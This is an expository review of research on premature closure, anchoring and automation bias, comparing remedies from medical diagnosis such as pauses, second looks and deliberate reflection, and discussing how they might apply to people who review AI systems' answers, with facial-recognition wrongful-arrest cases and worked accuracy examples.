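# Which Interventions Against Premature Closure Work for People Who Supervise AI Judgments

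## Premature closure, anchoring and the task of reviewing an AI's answer

Premature closure means accepting an answer as final before considering and checking the reasonable alternatives. The term is used mainly in research on medical diagnosis, where researchers have tested remedies for more than two decades, from pauses to checklists and training courses. Many people now do work somewhat like diagnosis when they review an AI system's face match, reading of a scan or draft decision and accept, correct or reject it. These reviewers can also stop too early, but it is an open question how far the medical remedies would help them.

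The neurologist Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, comments on the case of a 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy found evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made this their provisional diagnosis and treated him with steroids and a second drug. He felt better, but follow-up scans showed the lesions growing. Nobody reconsidered the diagnosis, and the doctors stopped treating it as provisional, both in their notes and in their thinking. Four months after his first visit he returned disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. His early improvement had been weak evidence for vasculitis, because steroids also reduce the swelling around a tumour.

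In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit over what looks like the same error, this time with a machine's answer. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, accuses a police detective of relying solely on a facial recognition match to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to the complaint, under the police department's own policy a match is a lead and cannot establish identity by itself. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling did not settle the facts. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the complaint in a similar suit, which alleges that the arresting officer conceded under oath that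 such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none.

### Telling the terms apart

Vasculitis was a sensible working diagnosis, as Newman-Toker argues, and a face match is a sensible lead. Both cases are premature closure because somebody treated a starting point as a conclusion.

Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information, or the first answer met, and adjusting too little afterwards. It concerns how a person weighs evidence, while closure concerns when they stop considering it. The vasculitis team kept ordering scans but gave the results too little weight, so they anchored as well as closed. The Kentucky detective, if the complaint is right, simply stopped, and so had no later evidence to underweight. In practice the two occur together so often that UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on diagnostic reasoning, gives them a single row in its table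 of biases. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, separate them more sharply. They treat premature closure as the result of a doctor placing too much confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, rather than as a bias itself. The distinction has some practical importance, because a person who has stopped looking needs a reason to start again, while a person who is anchored may look at plenty of further evidence and still misread it.

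Availability bias is judging an answer more likely because a similar case comes easily to mind. Nothing in either story suggests it. It would have played a part if one of the doctors had treated a memorable case of vasculitis the month before, or if the detective had been thinking of an earlier case that the software had solved.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observations. No machine proposed vasculitis, so only the arrest could be an example, and even that is uncertain, because a detective in a hurry might have accepted a colleague's tip just as quickly. A Florida case is a better example. It is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years that CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* links to facial recognition. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville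 Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the detective already had evidence against the match when he applied for a warrant: a licence-plate database indicated that the suspect's vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident, the suspect lived in a distant city, and his distinctive features differed from those of the man on camera. If the allegations are true, the detective favoured the software's match over the evidence in his own file.

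Overreliance and underreliance describe what a person does, whatever the mental cause, so experimenters can count them. Overreliance is agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. Osorio's arrest would count as one case of overreliance, whether the cause was automation bias, premature closure or haste. If the software had identified the real culprit and the detective had rejected the match, that would have been underreliance. One cause of underreliance is algorithm aversion, the habit of dismissing a recommendation just because a machine made it.

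### Fast and slow thinking

Most of the remedies assume that thinking involves two processes, one fast, intuitive and based on recognising patterns, the other slow, analytical and effortful. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, illustrate the two with a patient who has obesity, poorly controlled diabetes and a painful, warm, red left leg. A doctor thinking fast recognises cellulitis, a skin infection. A doctor thinking more slowly also notices the recent surgery, the immobility after it and the oral contraceptives on the medication list, and adds a clot in a deep vein to the possibilities. In this theory, premature closure means accepting a fast answer without examining it slowly, and the remedy is to prompt slow thinking, for example with a pause or a form to fill in. But slow thinking also produces mistakes. UCSF CODEX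 notes that it taxes a limited working memory, and Hartigan and colleagues add that a deliberating doctor may override their own sound judgment in deference to a senior colleague or an outside resource. A reviewer who deferred in this way to a mistaken AI would let its error through. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that, because both processes are prone to error, the theory has limited power to explain diagnostic mistakes, and researchers still dispute whether bias or missing knowledge causes more of them.

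### How often doctors close too early

Much of this research relies on a figure from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which examined 100 errors by internists, found through autopsies, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the team identified 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. System problems such as poor communication or inefficient procedures contributed to 65% of the 100 cases, and cognitive problems to 74%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

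That finding comes from a collection of errors, which excludes cases in which a doctor stopped early and was right, so it cannot show how risky early stopping is. Reviewers who know how a case ended will also find it easier to see where the doctor should have kept thinking, a hindsight problem that Newman-Toker warns of in retrospective judgments of diagnostic error.

Later counts broadly agree, though they are smaller or use weaker methods. *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, 2022) asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and say which of ten listed biases had contributed. They most often chose anchoring (60.0%), premature closure (58.5%) and availability bias (46.2%), and named about three biases per error. The physicians were explaining old and often painful cases after reading a sheet that described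 the biases, so their answers are better evidence of what doctors recognise in themselves than of what went wrong. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, observers watched the reasoning as it happened. The most frequent errors were anchoring, premature closure and "search satisfying", which means stopping a search once something is found, and participants who anchored were also more likely to close early. By contrast, *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, also from Japan, found that overconfidence, confirmation bias (looking for support for what one already believes), availability and anchoring were the most common biases, and that premature closure was rarer than in earlier work. Some of the disagreement probably comes from labelling, since the same mistake can be classed as anchoring, overconfidence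 or premature closure.

Al Essa and colleagues tried to avoid the labelling by measuring closure as it happens. Fifty-eight medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases, each with three versions: one without a misleading detail, one with it at the beginning, and one with it at the end. In one case the patient had cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years before. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came late and 0.11 when it came early. The main rival explanation to closure is that misleading information makes people consider competing hypotheses, which should slow their reading. Students who saw the detail late read at about the normal pace, but those who saw it early read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, apparently because they had settled on an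 answer and were skimming the rest.

This is the most direct evidence so far that closure occurs in the reader's mind and is not only a judgment reviewers make afterwards. But the participants were preclinical students who got most cases wrong in every condition, and they were told to work quickly and that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have read faster because of confirmation bias, reading on only to verify what they already believed.

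### Forming an answer and being handed one

A diagnostician forms a first answer from the patient's history, examination and tests, and so has seen at least some of the evidence before there is an answer to settle on. Someone reviewing an AI's answer may see the answer before the evidence. The answer is complete, often fluent and supported by reasons, and the reviewer has seen none of the doubts or options discarded along the way. The vasculitis case involved a similar problem to a small degree. The pathologist who read the biopsy was uncertain, but that uncertainty was never properly conveyed to the treating team, who worked from what looked like a confirmed result.

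*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined whether mentioning a diagnosis before the doctor sees the patient affects what the doctor tests for. It covered 108,019 visits to emergency departments of the US Veterans Affairs system by patients with heart failure who were short of breath, which can be caused by worsening heart failure or by something else, such as a clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits that note mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested 8.8% of this group for a lung clot, against 13.4% of the others, and when they did test, they started about 15 minutes later. Yet nearly the same share of each group was found to have a clot within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), so the note did not indicate a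 lower risk. Because the study is observational, the note may not have caused the difference in testing. The nurse may have known something that the records omit, or the patients may have told the doctor the same story they had told the nurse. But the note was true, only a few characters long and came with no argument, so an AI's paragraph of reasons is presumably a stronger anchor.

*Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a short workshop paper by de Brito Duarte and Campos, draws on other researchers' experiments to describe two complications in using AI advice. The first is timing. An AI recommendation shown from the outset can act as the anchor. If it appears only after the reviewer has formed a view, that view becomes the anchor, so the reviewer accepts a matching recommendation with little scrutiny and may not be swayed by a conflicting one. Whoever designs the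 reviewer's screen can choose this order, which a diagnostician cannot. The second complication is the explanation that comes with the AI's answer. It gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also increase overreliance, partly because a demanding explanation uses up the effort that checking needs. The paper mainly describes what can go wrong rather than measuring how often it does.

Doubt also has different consequences for doctors and reviewers. A doctor who asks what else an illness could be may lose some time and perhaps order an unnecessary test, but she only occasionally abandons a correct diagnosis. A reviewer who doubts a system that is right nine times in ten will mostly doubt correct answers. If the doubt leads the reviewer to reject answers, some of those rejections will be mistakes that the reviewer would not otherwise have made.

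### Scoring a remedy

A fair score for a remedy therefore has to count both kinds of mistake. If *a* is the AI's own accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is right, then

total accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

where the two accuracies in brackets are those of the reviewer's final decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI recommends paying or refusing 100 insurance claims and is right about 80 of them, so that *a* is 0.8. The reviewer can only approve a recommendation or overturn it, which means that overturning a wrong one always produces the right decision. The insurer then introduces a remedy that makes reviewers more sceptical.

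| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 80 claims where the AI is right | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Correct decisions on the 20 claims where the AI is wrong | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 10% |
| Total accuracy | 82% | 82% |

In the formula, total accuracy is 0.82 both before the remedy (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) and after it (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50). Overreliance has fallen by 20 percentage points, which would look like a clear success in a trial that reported nothing else, but the insurer decides no more claims correctly than before. Per 100 claims, reviewers catch four more wrong recommendations and reject four more good ones. With a more accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would have lowered total accuracy, so a remedy of this kind has a break-even error rate. Total accuracy treats all mistakes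 as equal, which they seldom are; a police department might accept losing four good leads to avoid four wrongful arrests.

Many trials report a standardised effect size (Cohen's *d* or Hedges' *g*), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This lets readers compare results from tests with different scales. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Al Essa and colleagues planned their experiment around an accuracy gain of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives an effect size of 0.75.

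## Pauses and instructions to slow down

The obvious remedy for premature closure is to make people take longer. A plain pause gives a person extra time, or an instruction to be careful or look again, without guidance on what to think about. Structured reflection has the person follow a fixed written procedure, such as listing the evidence against a first answer. A plain pause is easy to introduce because it requires no training or knowledge of the subject. A software designer can add one by disabling a reviewer's "approve" button for half a minute.

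The argument for pausing has three premises: errors come from fast, intuitive thinking; a person with more time will use it to think slowly; and slow thinking will find the error. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A doctor may spend an extra minute rereading the same lines with the same answer in mind, and a doctor who has never heard of a disease will not think of it no matter how much time she has.

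### Speed and accuracy

Several experiments found that quick diagnoses were right more often than slow ones, the opposite of what we would expect if fast thinking caused most errors. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates and found that quicker answers were considerably more likely to be right, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. The pattern held in 23 of the 25 cases when the researchers analyzed each separately, and it remained when they adjusted for the graduates' licensing exam scores.

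Even so, the fast graduates may have been better diagnosticians. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, therefore compared the time each doctor spent on correct and incorrect diagnoses. Their 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) took an average of 115 seconds over cases they got right and 129 seconds over cases they got wrong, an effect size of 0.37. The team also tried to induce availability bias by first showing the residents a similar-looking case with a different diagnosis, but this had no significant effect. The few errors that did match the earlier case took 115 seconds, the same as correct answers, while other errors took 136. This would fit the idea that settling on a wrong diagnosis too early feels much like being right, but the difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant.

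These comparisons don't show that speed improves diagnosis, because nobody assigned the times and the difficulty of a case affects both how long a doctor takes and whether the answer is right. A doctor who recognises pneumonia answers quickly, while one who is stuck keeps reading and is often still wrong. Staal and colleagues suggest that difficulty partly explains their result.

Whether taking longer goes with higher or lower accuracy also depends on how difficult the cases are. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues chose eight cases for their difficulty, and physicians who took longer over a first diagnosis tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.23). *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, a review by Mamede and Schmidt (2017), describes a large analysis of residents' answers in an American certification exam. Correct answers tended to be faster than incorrect ones on simple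 cases and slower on complex ones.

Two randomised trials found that doctors diagnosed worse under time pressure. *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016) randomly divided 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia into two groups and told one group after every case that they were behind schedule. The hurried group spent 96 seconds per case, against 152 for the other group, and scored 0.33 for accuracy, against 0.51. In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018), the doctors under pressure were also more stressed and considered fewer possible diagnoses. Stress may have caused some of this effect, rather than the lost time alone. Taking time away from a doctor who needs it can do harm, but these results don't show that giving doctors more time than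 they would normally take helps.

### Instructions to be careful

*The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) tested whether telling doctors to take more care makes their diagnoses more accurate. Second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer, just after a licensing exam. The 96 who took part in 2010 were told to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 were told to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but the careful group got 45.0% right and the quick group 44.5%, a difference well within chance.

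The two groups came from successive years rather than random assignment, so a difference between the cohorts could have hidden a small benefit. Mamede and Schmidt make a more serious objection, that 20 extra seconds is too little for careful and reflective diagnosis. If they are right, the trial hardly tested slow thinking. But it did test the instruction, which added only those 20 seconds. An organisation that prints "review carefully" above an AI's recommendation has little reason to expect its reviewers to slow down more than that.

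Ilgen and colleagues tested a more demanding instruction than a plain pause in two experiments, which Mamede and Schmidt compare. Some participants gave the first diagnosis that seemed plausible. Others had to summarise the case, list the diagnoses they were considering and set out the findings for and against each before choosing. This directed analysis produced more accurate diagnoses in the first experiment. In the second, with 393 students, trainees and faculty, it made no significant difference, although case complexity and the clinician's experience did. Ilgen's team suspected that small changes in method explained the different results, and that participants in the first experiment may have used the analysis mainly to check a diagnosis they already had.

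Other attempts to encourage care have worked no better. Mamede and Schmidt cite an experiment in which telling doctors that the cases were extremely complex improved diagnoses by 27%, but *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, by Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, reports that a benefit from such a warning did not reappear with new cases. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which slowing down did not improve accuracy even on cases designed to provoke bias, where it should help most. They conclude that the strategy has not yet proven effective.

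### Second looks

Unlike a request to be careful, a request to look again comes when there is already an answer to check, which may matter. Monteiro and colleagues gave 47 residents 20 minutes to diagnose 16 written cases. They then asked the residents to go through all the cases again and reconsider the evidence before confirming or changing each diagnosis. A randomly chosen half could reread the full cases, while the other half saw only each patient's main complaint and a photograph.

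The residents revised 60 of their 745 diagnoses, or 8%, although only 309 had been fully correct. On average, they spent 97 seconds reading a case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. Sixteen revisions replaced a wrong or partly right diagnosis with a correct one, and three did the reverse. Most of the rest replaced one wrong or partly right diagnosis with another. The average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, which was statistically significant but of little practical use. Residents who could reread the full case made more revisions but did not become more accurate.

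The residents tended to revise their weaker diagnoses, which had scored 0.64 on the first attempt, against 1.25 for those they left alone. But they failed to fully correct 420 of the 436 diagnoses that were wrong or partly right. Monteiro and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, since residents who knew the disease had mostly recognised it the first time and another look could not help those who didn't know it. Poor judgement of their own certainty may also contribute. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents' average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy, which weakens the case for the common advice to slow down only when unsure.

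*Think Twice* provides the best evidence on the other side. Its 167 physicians, who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam, wrote down a quick first diagnosis for each of the eight difficult cases, then turned the page, saw the same case again and gave a final diagnosis. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.26. Three of the four groups had to write down evidence for or against their first diagnosis, which is a step towards structured reflection. The fourth group, which saw the case again with no instructions, rose from 0.21 to 0.23. This was the smallest rise of the four, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

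Mamede and colleagues argue that a request to revise sets off a search for mistakes, which a general request to be careful from the start does not. This would explain both their result and the null result of Norman and colleagues. It accounts less well for the tiny gain in Monteiro's experiment, where the residents also had a first answer to check. Timing is one likely reason for the difference. The Swiss physicians returned to each case at once, with all of its details in front of them, while Monteiro's residents came back only after finishing the whole set, half of them without the details. Both experiments also asked for a fast first answer, so some of the gain may only have come from correcting errors caused by the hurry. Other plain rechecks have had mixed results. Mamede and Schmidt report that dermatologists improved by about 10% when they reviewed each diagnosis, while doctors who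 rechecked their readings of heart tracings without guidance did not improve.

When someone reviews an AI's answers, whether the changes correct errors or introduce them matters as much as how many changes there are. Monteiro's residents corrected 3.7% of their wrong or partly right answers and spoiled 1.0% of their right ones, a net gain because more than half of their answers needed correcting. If reviewers changed an AI's answers at the same rates, and the AI was right 90% of the time, a second look at 1,000 cases would correct about four answers and spoil about nine. Corrections and spoiled answers would balance if the AI was right about 79% of the time. These rates rest on only 16 corrections and three spoiled answers, and people may treat a machine's answers differently from their own, so the figures illustrate the problem rather than predict results.

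### Pauses in working clinics

Clinics also have to decide which patients warrant a pause. An academic primary care practice in the United States chose patients who had come back for a second urgent care visit within two weeks, since a return may mean the first diagnosis was wrong. Two days after the second visit, the clinician received an email with a short form to fill in. It covered the working diagnosis, any features that did not fit it, whether the patient might have something as serious as cancer or a clot, and whether the clinician now wanted to do anything differently. The form took only a few minutes, but these questions make it more than a plain pause.

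The clinic sent 135 alerts to volunteer clinicians, who answered 82 of them, on average more than six days after the visit. They named something that did not fit the working diagnosis in 59% of the answers, but planned a new step, such as ordering a test or referring the patient to a specialist, in only 13%. Six months later the diagnosis had changed in 11 of the 82 cases, including one in which it changed from muscular back pain to metastatic cancer. Diagnoses changed at rates that did not differ significantly between patients whose clinicians had planned a new step and those whose clinicians had not. The clinic followed no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the pauses prevented any errors. The clinicians' main suggestion was to receive the prompt during the visit, when they could still act on it with the patient in the room.

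*Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital version in which residents got a pocket card with a guided time-out, to use on any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. They used it on only seven patients in three months, mainly for lack of time, and each use took about 20 minutes. How often and how soon the diagnosis changed did not differ significantly from 25 similar patients in the previous three months, but seven patients were too few to reliably show a difference. Reviewers who work through a queue of AI outputs are likely to skip pauses for the same reason, unless the software imposes them.

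### Delay in AI-assisted work

Software can impose a delay before or after the AI's answer appears. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) studied delays before the answer in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, using online and in-person experiments on simple visual recognition tasks. They varied how long an algorithm took to respond and how good its advice was. When the algorithm was slower, participants followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

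People may also take a slow answer to be a worse one. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trust an algorithm less when it responds slowly. Lower trust could explain why Park's participants followed bad advice less, but not why they followed good advice more. The wait must have helped them tell good advice from bad, perhaps because they had begun to form their own view before the advice arrived. Buçinca and colleagues later tested a 30-second wait as one of their forcing functions.

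*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) examined the effect of giving people more or less time to consider an AI's answer that is visible from the start. In the first of its two experiments, 47 online workers predicted whether school students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as study hours, absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction shown. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. For eight of these students, the experimenters had reversed a correct AI prediction to create errors that the participants knew enough to catch.

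Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time with either time limit, so the extra time did not make them reject the AI's answers in general. But the AI was also wrong about seven of those 28 students without any tampering, and at a 10% disagreement rate participants must have accepted most of those errors, even with 25 seconds. More time helped where people already had the knowledge to see the mistake, much as it did for Monteiro's residents.

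Since nobody can give every case unlimited time, the researchers in the second experiment tried to allocate it where it would help most. The AI now had only seven of the ten facts, so that participants had information it lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 479 people to five groups. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its predictions and had about 17.5 seconds per student on average. Two of these four groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of those two also saw a label indicating low or high confidence.

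| Group | Correct, all students | Correct where the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Total accuracy barely changed, and no way of dividing the time made people with the AI more accurate than people without it. The AI alone got 60% right. On cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the group without AI got 61.8% right in 25 seconds, while the group with targeted time but no label got 37.5% right in the same time. People could therefore solve most of these cases in 25 seconds, but that was too little time to undo the effect of having seen a wrong answer.

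Targeting the time also made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was high. The unlabelled group agreed with it in 84% of these cases, against about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing, and lost some correct answers as a result. The experimenters suspect that long waits on the AI's weakest cases made it look less reliable than it was. Adding the label reduced this distrust and brought the only clear improvement on the AI's low-confidence errors. Because no group saw the label without the targeted time, the experiment cannot separate their effects, though the targeted time alone brought almost no improvement on those errors.

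Both sets of experiments used far simpler AI than the systems people review in 2026. The AI in *Deciding Fast and Slow* was a basic statistical model that output only "pass" or "fail". A reviewer may need more than 25 seconds just to read several paragraphs of argument, so the specific times do not carry over. The label's effect is more likely to carry over, because the label gave people a reason to doubt a particular answer, which a delay alone does not do.

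## Structured reflection on a single case

In structured reflection, people look for their own reasons to doubt an answer, without relying on a label from the AI. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed the best-known version, which they call deliberate reflection. Most of the trials come from their own research programme.

### The procedure

Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, set out these steps:

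1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that a patient with this disease should have, but this patient does not.
5. Assume that the first diagnosis is wrong, write down an alternative, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further alternatives.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

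Step 4 is the least familiar. An absent symptom is easy to overlook because nothing in the case description points to it, so the doctor has to work out what the disease would normally cause and then check for it. According to Mamede and Schmidt, the order of the steps also matters. The doctor considers alternatives after looking at evidence that fits the first diagnosis badly, so that this evidence can suggest them.

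Their example is a 48-year-old man who suddenly developed a cough, breathlessness and a tight chest while climbing the stairs. He had had two similar attacks in the past month, both during physical work, and each passed within hours. He had smoked heavily for about 20 years but had stopped. His doctors heard wheezing, and his blood oxygen was low during the attack and normal afterwards. A fourth-year medical student filled in the form, and this table gives the main entries.

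| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, cough, attacks after exercise that pass | First attack in middle age, no allergies, no family history | Prolonged breathing out, use of extra muscles to breathe | 1 |
| Clot in the lung | Breathlessness, tight chest, smoker | Normal breathing rate, clear chest X-ray | Coughing blood, recent immobility | 2 |
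| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long-time smoker, middle-aged, wheezing | Symptoms come and go | Constant cough, phlegm | 3 |

The student ranked asthma first, but now had a written list of findings that did not fit it and two other diagnoses to test for. The table also shows how much the exercise depends on knowledge. The student counted the clear X-ray against a clot, although it does little to rule one out, particularly in a patient who is short of oxygen. A doctor who knew this might have ranked the clot higher.

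A reviewer could apply the same steps to an AI's verdict. In an invented example, an AI recommends refusing an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen because a pipe had been leaking slowly for months and the policy covers only sudden damage. The reviewer treats this verdict as the first diagnosis. She lists the evidence the AI mentioned in support of it, which is the age of the pipe and a stain on the wall. She then finds evidence against it, a plumber's invoice for a burst joint. Months of leaking should also have left mould and raised the water bills, but the photographs show no mould and the bills are normal. She writes down a sudden burst as the alternative and repeats the steps. Only the stain counts against a burst, and it may be older than the leak. She ranks the burst first and sends an inspector.

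The AI had already filled in the first column. Most of the benefit came from the other two, and she had to open the claim file to fill those in. If she had worked from the AI's summary, she would have been reflecting on evidence that the AI had selected. Mamede and Schmidt describe a similar result in medicine in their earlier review. Residents who used a checklist to verify a diagnosis made on a heart and lung simulator improved only if they could examine the simulator again.

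### Complex cases and misleading details

Reflection should help most where a quick answer is likely to be wrong. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte tested this with 42 residents in northeastern Brazil (*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, 2008). The residents diagnosed 16 written cases, some simple and some complex, either by pattern recognition or by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference overall, but it improved the diagnosis of complex cases and not of simple ones.

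*Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (2010) describes a second experiment, with 34 residents and 50 fourth-year students in Rotterdam. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection improved the residents' accuracy by more than 35% on complex cases and again made no difference on simple ones. Reflection helped the students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse with it than with a quick answer.

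A 35% improvement sounds larger than it is, because it is relative to a low starting point and leaves out the simple cases. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same experiment in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*. Over all cases, the residents got 58 of 136 diagnoses right (43%) when they answered quickly and 71 of 136 (52%) when they reflected. Five experienced internists also picked out the details in each case that were likely to mislead. For instance, a doctor who notices that a patient with weak limbs takes a statin may blame the drug, which can damage muscle, and miss an overactive thyroid. When the residents reflected, their errors that matched such a detail fell from 29 to 16, a drop equal to the gain in correct diagnoses, while their other errors hardly changed. Reflection did not change the students' accuracy over all cases.

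The internists identified the misleading details after the experiment, so the reanalysis cannot prove that those details caused the errors. The comparison also favored reflection, because the researchers told participants in the quick condition that they would have time for a word puzzle after each case only if they diagnosed it quickly. Doctors working at their normal pace might have less to gain from reflection.

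Arzy, Brezis and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading one detail*, gave 51 attending doctors ten cases, each with a single misleading detail. The doctors got 90% of the diagnoses wrong, compared with 30% without the detail. Warning them that some information might be misleading did not help. A short procedure similar to structured reflection reduced the error rate by nearly 50%. The doctors named the detail that had led them to their diagnosis, set it aside, and formed another diagnosis without it.

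The result is impressive for such a simple step, especially among senior doctors. But every case was designed to mislead, so discarding the leading clue was nearly always a good idea. In ordinary work the leading clue is usually a good one, and the experiment cannot show how often discarding it would make doctors abandon a correct diagnosis. A reviewer could likewise discard the main fact supporting an AI's answer, but would risk rejecting a correct answer.

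### Inducing a bias and undoing it

In the best-known trial, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede's team induced availability bias and then used reflection to correct it. Eighteen first-year and 18 second-year residents began by judging proposed diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four cases again using the reflection procedure. The table gives the residents' average scores out of 4.

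| | Other cases, quick | Lookalike cases, quick | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |

The second-year residents showed the bias. They scored lower on the lookalikes and gave the earlier, now wrong, diagnosis twice as often as without the earlier exposure. Reflection reversed most of the drop in their scores. The first-year residents did not show the bias, and scored higher on the lookalikes than on the other cases. But they also improved with reflection, so at least part of the benefit probably came from something other than removing a bias.

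The improvement may have come from the second look. Everyone was seeing the lookalikes for the second time, and no group looked again without the procedure. Hartigan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Rotterdam experiment, where the residents may have improved because they were less biased or because they had more time. *Think Twice* strengthens this doubt, because Mamede and colleagues found that writing down evidence had no significant advantage over simply returning to the case.

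A follow-up, *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, used a more realistic source of bias. Thirty-eight residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases and, six hours later, diagnosed a set of cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection again reversed the loss in accuracy, but as before, the residents were reflecting on cases they had already diagnosed. The bias is also less reliable than these two trials suggest, since Staal and colleagues could not induce it in 117 residents.

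### Skin lesions and confidence

Examining the evidence against an answer might improve people's calibration, the match between their confidence and their accuracy. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) measured calibration in 61 final-year medical students in Brazil, who saw 12 photographs of skin lesions with no medical history. The students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, one group reflected, using a version of the procedure without the "expected but absent" step, while the other searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

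The reflection group got 49.7% right and the puzzle group 38.4%, a large effect size of 0.84. However, the reflection group was already ahead before it reflected, by 46.0% to 40.5%. It gained 3.8 percentage points, less than half a photograph out of 12, while the puzzle group lost 2.1. The difference between those changes, about six points, is a fairer estimate of the effect. It is roughly half of the 11-point gap in final scores, but was still statistically significant. The researchers assigned whole teaching groups in alternation instead of randomising individual students, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

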